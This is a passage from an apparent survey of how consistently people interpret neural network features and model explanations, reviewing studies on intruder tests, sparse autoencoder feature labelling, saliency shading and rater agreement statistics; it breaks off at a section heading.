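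Eight workers saw each list, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the inserted word. The score measures how often workers agreed with the model, which can be very different from how often they agreed with each other. One topic consisted of "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of the eight workers wrongly picked "taxis" as the intruder. At most one worker found the real intruder, so the topic scored no more than 0.125. Yet 21 of the 28 pairs of workers (75%) gave the same answer, compared with about 17% if everyone had guessed. The workers agreed about which words belong together in ordinary English. But the articles came from the *New York Times*, which has good reason to mention taxis and city politics together, so the model may have found a real pattern in the newspaper.

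A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, since workers who all find the inserted word also agree with each other. A low score has several possible causes. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that readers typically choose at random when a topic is hard to interpret, so a low score may reflect guessing rather than different opinions. Ambiguous words may also lower scores. Chang and colleagues found slightly lower scores for topics whose words have more dictionary senses, but the correlation was weak (−0.235). They also removed proper nouns from the articles because early versions of the task had required too much background knowledge. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, researchers have rarely, if ever, run the test on specialist text, partly because human annotation is expensive.

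*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) reviews both the intruder task and its main alternative, which was to ask people to rate each topic, usually on a three-point scale. Experimenters know the answer to the intruder task in advance, but they can only compare a rating with other ratings.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an experiment on image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of the network and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two further images activates it more. They made this prediction without having to put an interpretation into words. Thirty people judged each of 767 units from nine networks. When the examples were photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse when the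 examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. The networks are now old, so the 80% is a poor guide to current models, but few experiments have tested so many people on the same units.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared each participant with the network, not with other participants, but participants' accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often they agreed with each other. If everyone had an 80% chance of being right on every unit, independently of the others, two participants would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa would be 0.36. But units varied a lot in difficulty, which raises agreement. If everyone were right on half the units and 60% of people were right on each of the rest, average accuracy would still be 80%, but two participants would agree 76% of the time and kappa would be 0.52. The published dataset includes every individual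 choice, so anyone could calculate the actual agreement.

People could agree perfectly on this task and still interpret the unit differently. Someone who thinks a unit detects brown snakes and someone who thinks it detects long, thin objects will both choose a photograph of a snake over one of a teapot. Their choices would differ only on a pair such as a bicycle chain and a teapot, and the procedure doesn't select pairs that distinguish between the interpretations people hold.

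### Sorting features into categories

People given a list of categories have no answer key, but they still choose from options that somebody else wrote. The three experts who tested Kim and colleagues' software sorted features of Gemma-2-9b into five categories. For each feature, they had passages that activate it and descriptions written by three language models.

- *Well-Explained*: the descriptions capture what the passages share.
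- *Missed Syntax*: the descriptions leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a common prefix.
- *Missed Context*: they leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy Activation*: the passages have no coherent pattern.
- *Incoherent Splitting*: two features divide one concept between them without a sensible boundary.

Kappa for the three pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The experts gave a final category by hand to 233 features, but only 33 had labels from more than one expert, and only 13 had labels from all three. The published totals imply that the pairs shared 16, 18 and 25 features. If the kappas come from those features, changing one verdict in the smallest group would change that pair's percent agreement by about six points. The shared features weren't a random sample, because the software chose what to recommend to each expert partly based on that expert's earlier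 answers.

Kim and colleagues found that the experts differed mainly in how strictly they drew the line between *Well-Explained* and *Noisy Activation*. Suppose fifteen of a feature's twenty passages are about court rulings and the other five have nothing in common. A lenient expert accepts the description "court rulings" and a strict one calls the feature noisy, though both may see the same thing in the passages. Neither definition fits this case, because *Well-Explained* requires a match across all the passages and *Noisy Activation* requires that there be no coherent pattern. A rule such as "accept if at least three-quarters fit" would remove the disagreement without changing anyone's view of the feature.

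The categories also produced some much larger differences between the experts, but these are mostly artefacts of using a classifier. After the experts labelled features by hand, the classifier extended each expert's decisions to all 16,384 features. It put 70 features in *Missed Syntax* for one expert, 820 for another and 1,187 for the third. The experts had placed only three, four and six features there by hand, so small differences between their decisions could grow into a gap of more than a thousand features.

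Kim and colleagues recommend pooling the judgements of several experts, and their results seem at first to support this strongly. They scored the judgements against a reference set using macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 score combines the share of features placed in it that belong there with the share of its features that were correctly placed. The experts scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41 individually, pairs scored 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together scored 0.62. A simple rule based on automatic scores reached 0.36.

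Most of that gain came from having experts' labels for more of the features. Each individual score combines the expert's own labels with a classifier's labels for the features the expert hadn't examined, and the classifier's labels were poor. On the features each expert had labelled by hand, the scores were already 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, about the same as the pooled score. Pooling replaced the classifier's labels with labels from an expert who had examined the feature, for a net gain of 158 correct labels summed over the three sessions. Majority voting, which is how pooling would correct one person's idiosyncrasies, changed 21 labels for a net gain of 9.

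The reference set is also a weak standard of correctness. A language model and one member of the research team labelled the 233 features independently, and the team member then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels. This took about eight hours, so the team member had more time per feature than the experts did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the final labels reflect one person's understanding of the categories and are not independent ground truth. A score of 0.62 measures how well three people agree with a fourth. The score also depends heavily on a few features, because *Missed Syntax* and *Missed Context* make up two-fifths of it but cover only 27 of the 233 features.

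The researchers could identify the cause of one difference between the experts. Two experts read the activating passages and formed a hypothesis before looking at the machine-written descriptions. The third read a summary of the descriptions first and later reversed three verdicts, including the one on the "citation omitted" feature. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. The other two experts showed no such effect. Only one person read the summary first, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that the order in which people read the same evidence may affect how they interpret it. Kim and colleagues propose making users look at the passages first.

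### Judging a description that somebody else wrote

People can reach high agreement when they rate an interpretation instead of choosing a category for the feature. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently checked 40 features without seeing the system's scores. Each interpretation described what activates the feature, which words the model becomes more likely to produce when someone amplifies it, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism, and amplifying it makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

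Besides the weighted kappa of 0.841 for how plausible the proposed connections were, the study reports what happens when a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass. The two researchers then agreed on 37 of the 40 features, with an ordinary kappa of 0.826. They also had to say what kind of connection each feature showed:

| Label | Meaning | Example of input → promoted output |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Both sides express the same core concept | construction materials → "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
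| Shift | The concepts differ, but the evidence supports a link | trucks → "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| Break | The evidence establishes no link | the word "progress" → "whilst", "enquiry" |

They agreed on the labels for only 28 features, and kappa was 0.576. The same two people judged the same features, so differences in expertise or evidence can't explain the drop. Having three options instead of two doesn't explain it either, because kappa already corrects for chance agreement. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 57% for the pass decisions and 29% for the labels.

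The labels probably caused more trouble because the boundary between them is unclear. For example, one feature responds to Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". The study labels it a Shift because a monarch evokes the wider subject of royalty, but someone could reasonably label it Equivalent because its inputs and outputs are both about royalty. Two people who disagree about this label could still expect the feature to do the same things.

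The sampling also helps explain the high agreement on plausibility. The 40 features had interpretations with low, middle and high automatic scores, and raters agree more easily when some items are clearly good and others clearly bad. The same two people would probably have reached a lower kappa on 40 borderline interpretations.

### Grouping and naming freely

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave readers much more freedom. They started from a network that identifies bird species and attached a small network that reproduces its score for one species using five units instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they made heat maps of the regions that activated the important units. Five people, who didn't know which unit each map came from, then sorted the maps for twelve species into groups that they defined and named themselves.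 They could leave out any map that made no sense to them.

The five people largely agreed about which maps to name. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that nobody did. People typically left 20% to 40% of the maps for a species unnamed, often because the highlighting fell on the edge of the picture or on the background. On average, two people both named 79% of the maps that at least one of them had named.

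Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two people's groups by matching each of one person's groups with at most one of the other's, choosing the matches that gave the most overlap. On average, 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into matched groups. The average was highest for the red-winged blackbird (96%) and lowest for the mallard and the common tern (both 69%). When the researchers let one person's group match several of the other's, so that "wing" could cover both "open wing" and "body", the overall average rose to 91%.

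Names varied more. In the one-to-one matches, weighted by the number of maps they contained, people used equivalent names only 57% of the time, even though "beak" and "nose" counted as equivalent. When a broader or narrower name also counted, such as "wing" for "open wing", the figure was 97.8%, so nearly all of the disagreement over names was about how finely to describe something. Exact matching can be sensitive to such differences. For the black-capped vireo, some pairs of people matched on every name and others on none, but the average was 88% once broader and narrower names counted.

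These percentages somewhat overstate how much the annotators agreed, because they aren't corrected for chance and the matching procedure looks for the best fit. Two people who each split the maps at random into two equal groups would score at least 50% on one-to-one matching. Under the more permissive rule, someone who put every map in a single group called "bird" would agree perfectly with everyone. The researchers had also removed groups of fewer than three images, where idiosyncratic ideas were most likely to appear.

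People's groups matched the network's units less well than they matched each other. On average, about two-thirds of the maps in a person's group came from the same unit. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 78%, but the result resembles that of the workers who agreed about "taxis". People sorted the maps by parts of a bird, and the small network's units need not correspond to those parts.

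The real disagreements were few, and most can be tested. In one case, the matching linked one person's "eye" group to another person's "head and wing" group. Covering the wing in those photographs would show whether the unit depends on it. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that one person may have named only the brightest part of the heat map while the other named everything that was lit up.

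### Whether agreement falls as freedom rises

| Study | Task | People per item | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Find the odd word among six | 8 | Match with the model | "taxis" topic: at most 1 of 8, though 7 of 8 agreed |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Choose between two images | 30 | Match with the network | About 80% |
| Kim and colleagues | Choose among five categories | 1 to 3 | Kappa | 0.481 to 0.663 |
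| *From Input to Output* | Pass or fail an interpretation | 2 | Kappa | 0.826 |
| *From Input to Output* | Choose among three kinds of connection | 2 | Kappa | 0.576 |
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues | Group heat maps freely | 5 | Best-match overlap | 78% |
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues | Name the groups freely | 5 | Equivalent names | 57% |
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues | Name the groups freely | 5 | Equivalent, broader or narrower names | 97.8% |

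The table doesn't show how the format affects agreement, because the two forced-choice studies measured something other than agreement between people, the bird study did not correct for chance, and the participants ranged from anonymous online workers to interpretability researchers. A fair test would give the same people the same features in every format, which none of these studies did.

Comparisons within a study are more informative, and they do show agreement falling when people have to draw a finer distinction. The two researchers agreed less about what kind of connection they saw than about whether it was plausible, and the bird annotators agreed less when naming than when grouping. In the bird study, the drop nearly disappears when the scoring accepts answers at different levels of detail. This fits better with the view that people answering in their own words see much the same thing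 and describe it more or less precisely than with the view that they see unrelated things, though the evidence comes from only five people and one kind of image.

Agreement depends on more than how freely people can answer. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study chose from a fixed list and agreed less than the two researchers who passed or failed interpretations, perhaps because borderline features didn't clearly fit any item on the list.

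Annotators can also agree because they all overlook the same thing. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe features of a small language model in their own words. They noticed that annotators often named a subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as every highlighted word being a plural noun. One of the experts in Kim and colleagues' study also said that surface patterns were easier to miss than meanings. If two annotators both write "politics" for a feature that responds to plural nouns, they agree but are both wrong. Testing the feature on plural nouns in sentences about another subject, such as vegetables, would reveal the mistake.

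### The same unit on different evidence

Researchers often look at different evidence about the same unit, and the resulting differences in interpretation can easily be mistaken for differences between the researchers themselves. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), researchers took directions in an early language model's activity, collected the sentences that scored highest along each one, and asked annotators whether those sentences had something in common. Annotators often found a pattern, but it depended on which dataset the sentences came from, so the same direction could seem to mean different things.

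Suppose a neuron responds to lists of names. In a collection of sports reports, the sentences that activate it most might all be team line-ups, while in an encyclopedia they might all be the casts of films. Someone who saw only the first set would label the neuron "football teams", and someone who saw only the second would label it "actors". Both labels would fit the sentences each person saw, but neither would correctly describe the neuron. If the two people saw each other's sentences, they might soon agree.

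*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* traces the effect to peculiarities of common datasets, the geometry of the model's activity and the annotators themselves. It also reports evidence that some directions have a meaning that holds across datasets. The annotators often disagreed about whether a set of sentences formed a pattern, and some found patterns much more readily than others. This is again a difference in strictness, but the problem is clearer here because a person who finds patterns easily will also find them where there are none.

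The choice of images matters within a single dataset too. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 80% result, participants chose between the two images that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. The team repeated the experiment on two networks, keeping the same example images but having participants choose between slightly less extreme images, taken from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell nearly to chance. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the second.

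Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate cluster of strong responses and found none, as activity tapered off smoothly. This is evidence against the idea that the harder test was unfair because units do something different at lower levels of activity. Participants seem to have learned what a unit's most extreme images look like without learning much about how it behaves otherwise. Even if they had all agreed on a name for the unit, the name might have described only those images.

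Sometimes the missing evidence is another feature. One of Kim and colleagues' experts looked at a feature that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". It seemed clear on its own. But the software showed a second feature beside it that responds only to "state", and the expert realised that the first feature covers every "sta" word except that one. Both descriptions were accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary. Anyone who examined the features one at a time would have had no reason to suspect this.

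### Ratings by a single person

Several influential results about interpretability rest on human ratings that can't reveal disagreement between raters. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, helped make sparse autoencoders popular by arguing that their features are far easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. One member of the team did all the scoring, without knowing which items were features and which were neurons.

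Many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the examples that activate them most strongly, so the team divided each feature or neuron's range of activity into eleven intervals and drew examples from all of them. The rater formed a hypothesis and scored each interval for confidence in that hypothesis, how well the examples and the feature or neuron's effect on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

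Only one person rated the features and neurons, so the study can't measure agreement between people. A lenient rater who doesn't know which items are neurons will be lenient to both kinds, so the rater's strictness probably has little effect on the gap between 12 and 0. It is less certain that 12 is a good score. The team called features quite interpretable if they scored above 8, a threshold they said they had set "very subjectively", and a stricter rater might put many of the same features below it.

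Having more raters doesn't help show whether people agree if the published results contain only averages. Marks and colleagues had several people rate features and neurons from 0 to 100, and report mean ratings of 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons and 52.8 for randomly chosen features. An average of 52.8 could mean that everyone found most features middling, or that one rater gave a feature 10 and another gave it 95. Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and warn that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

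Bricken and colleagues published an interface for browsing their features and invited readers to view them in random order and repeat the exercise. If a second person scored the same 412 intervals with the same rubric, their scores would provide the missing measure of agreement between scorers.

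## How people read and rate a finished explanation

Annotators who label neurons and features have to work out what the examples have in common. Most users of machine learning only read a finished explanation produced by software, such as a sentence with some of its words highlighted. One would expect these readers to differ much less than annotators do, because the explanation already contains the answer. Several experiments have tested this by keeping the explanation or the task fixed while changing the readers, the display or the instructions.

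### Reading importance from colour

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested a simple kind of explanation. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw short online reviews with each word shaded red, darker if the word had more influence on a model that classified the review's sentiment. For one word in each review, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model. Fifty people rated 150 reviews each, giving 7,500 ratings.

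The researchers assigned the shades at random rather than taking them from a model, and did so differently for each participant, so a word's shade was unrelated to its length or meaning. If long words still got higher ratings than short words of the same shade, people were misreading the display. The researchers could detect this without deciding which rating from 1 to 7 was correct for any shade.

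Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people did mostly read the explanation. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest this is because people partly rated which words they themselves would find important, which is an easier question. One participant gave a full stop a 3 despite its red shading, because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

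In a second study, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. In a third, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings using three kinds of display, which showed scores from a real attribution method instead of random ones. Apart from colour, word length was the only property that affected ratings in all three studies. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) used passages from Wikipedia and reproduced the effects of word length, capital letters and the sentence's position in the session.

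The display seems to cause at least part of the problem. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, the influence of word length disappeared. Adjusting the shades to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the drift over the session.

Readers may all misread the shading in the same way, so these results don't show that they disagree with one another. Some participants gave consistently higher ratings than others, and the researchers allowed for this in their statistical analysis. They also released their data, so anyone could calculate how large these differences were.

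Readers' own opinions are more likely to make them disagree. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people expect an AI system to decide as they would, and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. A mathematical model built on this idea predicted how well participants would anticipate the system's decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured values. If the theory is right, two people who would highlight different words to explain a decision will draw different conclusions from the same highlighting.

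### What makes a word important

People highlight different words, and the instructions they get affect which ones they choose. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked workers to mark the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. The workers already knew the right answer, such as whether a review was favourable, and marked the words that supported it. Three people annotated each text under each of seven sets of instructions. They were explaining the answer themselves, not reading a model's explanation, but researchers often use such annotations to judge whether a model's explanation is plausible.

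Careless work can easily look like disagreement in such a study. In a preliminary test, Chiang and Lee recruited workers who had more than 80% of their earlier work approved. About 17% of these workers' annotations of the common-sense questions marked no words, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such answers. For the main comparison, Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers and used only texts with an obvious answer.

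Four of the seven sets of instructions described what to mark only vaguely, for example as words that "support" the answer. Two others added four worked examples, which showed either single key words or whole phrases. The last set's instruction was to mark a word if removing it would make you less confident of the answer. On the film reviews, agreement was clearly highest with this removal test, and the worked examples didn't raise it.

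The examples did influence how much people marked. After seeing examples of whole phrases, annotators marked an average of 45% of the words in a review. Those who saw examples of single words marked 36%, and those who used the removal test marked 21%. But the examples didn't bring people to agree on which words to mark. This may be because an example shows the right answer for only one text, so people have to guess the rule behind it, whereas they can apply the removal test to any text.

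Much of the disagreement about the reviews therefore seems to have been about what "important" means, and a clearer question reduced it. But this evidence comes only from the reviews. On the common-sense questions, people agreed more overall, and most of the patterns from the reviews didn't appear. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because these texts were shorter and people share more common sense than taste in films.

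The choice of instructions can also change which explanation method looks best. Chiang and Lee compared the annotations of each review with the output of five feature-attribution methods, using the closest of the three annotators. When annotators had used the removal test, integrated gradients had the highest average kappa, at 0.47, and plain gradients scored 0.42. When annotators had seen examples of whole phrases, integrated gradients fell to 0.34 and plain gradients scored 0.41. The model and its explanations were the same in both comparisons.

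### Readers with and without a background in AI

Differences between readers may also come from what they already know. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in English. Another only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was, but participants weren't told this.

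Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they differed over the other two. Across all five qualities, people without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher. The students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. The gap was widest for understandability, where the students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were almost nine times the other group's.

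The students still found the announcing robot easier to understand than the one with the numbers, but they rated the one with the numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even if they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. Some people without an AI background were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

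These rankings measure impressions, and most participants had no way of knowing what the numbers meant. A few students correctly worked out that the robot always chose the action with the highest number, which would have let them predict its actions. The study therefore gives good evidence that the appeal of an explanation depends on its audience, but little about whether the two groups would understand a properly labelled explanation differently. The groups were similar in age and education, but they may also have differed in other ways, since one came from a single university and the other from Mechanical Turk.

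Background explains only part of the variation, because people who all lacked an AI background also disagreed with each other. When the researchers asked a group selected for this lack of technical knowledge to rank the three robots for intelligence, each robot came first, second and third about equally often, which is close to the most the group could disagree.

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people spend twenty minutes checking online comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The software highlighted the ten most influential words in each comment and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants then answered twelve questions about how the system worked. Their experience with AI predicted neither their scores nor their trust in the system. Of the characteristics measured, only age and openness to new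 ideas predicted scores, with older and more open participants scoring slightly lower.

This doesn't contradict the robot study. Nimmo and colleagues' participants rated their own experience with AI on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody rated it above 6, so the sample probably included few people like the AI students. Nimmo and colleagues also tested what people understood, while Ehsan and colleagues asked what people preferred.

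In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, the published regression coefficients imply that lay users' scores had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points out of fifteen, so people differed a good deal. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation, but that doesn't mean the differences were small. The results therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that lay users may be "much more similar to each other than they are different".

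They also asked people how well they understood the system. The correlation between these answers and the test scores was 0.014, practically zero, so at least in this study, the answers gave no useful indication of whether people had understood the explanation.

### Nine people rating the same explanations

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them, but rarely publish enough detail to show how far the raters agree. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The method stores statistics about each part of a network in structured records called Manifestation Units, which a language model uses to answer questions such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" Nine evaluators rated answers about a network that generates faces, and nine rated answers about an image classifier. They used a five-point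 scale for seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. They completed 315 evaluations for the face network and 297 for the classifier, which would mean 35 and 33 answers if each evaluator rated every answer.

The average rating was about 4 for both networks, but the raters hardly agreed on which answers were better. For the face network, the average intraclass correlation was 0.066, so differences between the answers accounted for less than 7% of the variation in ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.021. Two raters gave an answer the same rating 32.1% of the time and came within one point of each other 78.4% of the time.

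Chouman and colleagues argue that the reliability statistics are lower because experts apply stricter standards than beginners, not because raters disagree at random. They also say that agreement within one point shows "strong practical consistency". Readers can check both claims against the published figures.

Raters can easily agree within one point when most ratings are close to 4. If two raters ignored the explanations and independently gave a 3 with probability 20%, a 4 with probability 50% and a 5 with probability 30%, they would match exactly 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 38% of the time. They would differ by more than one point only when one gave a 3 and the other a 5, which would happen 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so they would be within one point 88% of the time. The real raters agreed less often on both measures. Spreading the hypothetical ratings a little more widely gives results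 almost identical to the real ones.

| | Average rating | Same rating | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for the face network | 4.01 | 32.1% | 78.4% |
| Random: 20% threes, 50% fours, 30% fives | 4.10 | 38.0% | 88.0% |
| Random: 5% twos, 22% threes, 40% fours, 33% fives | 4.01 | 32.0% | 78.2% |

The nine people's level of agreement is consistent with random rating, though it doesn't prove that they rated at random. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, gave a similar result. It was −0.022, so exact agreement was slightly below the level expected by chance.

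Experts gave lower ratings, but the gap is small compared with the total disagreement. For the face network, beginners gave an average rating of 4.17, intermediates 4.11 and experts 3.76. According to the published percentages, 46.3% of pairs of ratings differed by one point and 21.6% by at least two, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 × 1 + 0.216 × 4 = 1.33. If there were three evaluators at each level of expertise, the gaps between levels account for only about 0.10 of this, or 7%. Removing them would raise the intraclass correlation from 0.066 to about 0.07. For the classifier, the gaps account for about 12%, and removing them would raise the correlation from 0.060 to about 0.07.

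Individual raters may still have been strict or lenient for reasons unrelated to expertise. Chouman and colleagues do not report the version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in raters' average scores, which would show how much this matters.

They also argue that raters agreed on which qualities were strongest, citing Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same things, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The reported values are 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the classifier. If each of the nine evaluators ranked the seven qualities, random rankings would give an average W of 1/9, or about 0.111, so the classifier's value is below chance. The face network's value corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.17 between two people's rankings. The paper says that all groups rated coherence and specificity highest,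 but beginners gave the classifier's answers their highest marks for comprehensibility and correctness. Even a W of 1 would show only that people ranked the qualities in the same order, such as coherence above usefulness, not that they agreed on which answers were good.

The intraclass correlation may be low simply because the answers were about equally good, since they all came from the same system and the same kind of records. Similar quality lowers the correlation however careful the raters are. Adding some deliberately bad answers would test this. If the raters consistently marked those down, the low correlation would reflect the similarity of the answers more than any unreliability in the raters.

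### Data scientists at work

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. Six used charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, on a different model of similar accuracy. The researchers had planted several faults in the data and asked questions designed to expose these and other common problems.

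| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced by 38 | 4 |
| Education appeared twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

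Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, yet participants noticed only 2.5 of the six on average. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts did affect their judgment. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to put the model into use. Across all conditions, roughly two-thirds of participants gave the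 model a favourable rating for deployment.

Presentation also affected the survey results. People answered factual questions about the charts more accurately with the additive model than with SHAP, and found the task less demanding. Some of the variation among the eleven people in the first study may therefore have arisen because they used different tools.

People sometimes read a chart the same way but drew different conclusions from it. One participant said that the spike at 38 made sense, while someone in the survey asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Both had noticed what the model had learned, but they disagreed about whether the model should have learned it. Checking the data would have settled that.

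Together, the eleven participants found all six problems, which suggests that comparing notes would help. Many companies already do this. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) drew on interviews with 22 practitioners and found that interpreting a model often involves people in different roles comparing their ideas of how it works. Someone who knows the labour market might object that nothing special happens to incomes at 38, and a data engineer might then remember that 38 is the value used to fill in missing ages. Disagreement between readers is useful here because it leads them to a fault that each could have missed alone.

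### When the explanations themselves conflict

Two data scientists may also disagree because their software gave them different explanations. This disagreement between methods would remain even if everyone read every chart perfectly. Gradient methods score an input by how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, while SHAP compares the input with the average case. In the earlier example of an income that is already high enough for a loan, a gradient method would give income a score of zero, while SHAP might give it a large positive one. Both scores can be correct because they measure different things.

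Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often conflicted. The data scientists they asked often dealt with such conflicts using improvised rules of thumb. A disagreement between methods can therefore become one between people. If one analyst trusts SHAP out of habit and another chooses whichever result fits their expectations, they may report different explanations of the same prediction, even if they would read each chart the same way. They could find the source of their disagreement by swapping charts. If each then reaches the other's conclusion, the difference came from the methods.

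Few researchers who propose explanation methods test them on readers. Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, included a study with human participants (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). They filtered the papers by terms that suggest human involvement, so they may have missed some studies, and not every paper on the subject claims to help people understand a model. But even if ten times as many papers included a study, 93% would still have none.

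## Whether the same person gives the same reading twice

Nobody appears to have published a study in which people interpret a neuron, a feature or an explanation of a model, and then interpret it again a few weeks later. There are anecdotes, such as the expert in Kim and colleagues' study who reversed three verdicts within one session, and a researcher who changed their reading of the image classifier InceptionV1. The claim that a person's interpretations vary from one occasion to the next therefore rests mostly on analogy with other fields.

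In research on explaining AI, "test-retest reliability" doesn't always refer to whether a person gives the same reading twice. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses it to mean computing the same score twice for each concept and correlating the results. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) comes closer, because the same people fill in a questionnaire twice about their experience of an AI system's explanations. It counts a correlation above 0.7 between the two sets of scores as strong. But the correlation would be perfect even if everyone's score fell by one point, and someone could give the same ratings both times while interpreting the explanations differently.

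### What a second reading can reveal

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether 100 features are interpretable, and do it again a month later. Both times, they agree with each other on 80 of them. This could happen in two different ways.

In the first case, 60 features are easy to judge, and the evidence for the other 40 is so mixed that Ana and Ben are in effect guessing. They agree on the 60 and, by chance, on about 20 of the rest. In the second case, Ben is stricter than Ana and always rejects 20 features that she always accepts.

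| | Ana and Ben agree | Ana agrees with herself | Ben agrees with himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 features decided by coin toss | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 features on which they always differ | 80% | 100% | 100% |

If the coins explain the disagreement, neither Ana nor Ben has a view of those 40 features. Asking them to explain their perspectives would not help, though better evidence might.

Real disagreement is usually a mixture, and a little algebra separates the parts. Let a be the probability that Ana calls a particular feature interpretable on any one occasion, and b the probability that Ben does. Ana contradicts herself with probability 2a(1 − a), Ben contradicts himself with probability 2b(1 − b), and they contradict each other with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Then

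disagreement between them = average disagreement with themselves + (a − b)²

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, Ana contradicts herself 18% of the time and Ben contradicts himself 50% of the time, an average of 34%. They contradict each other 50% of the time, and the extra 16 points come from the lasting difference between them. Dividing the average self-disagreement by the disagreement between people gives the share of the latter that inconsistency alone would produce. This assumes that each person's second answer doesn't depend on the first and that neither person has changed between answers.

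### Experts who looked twice

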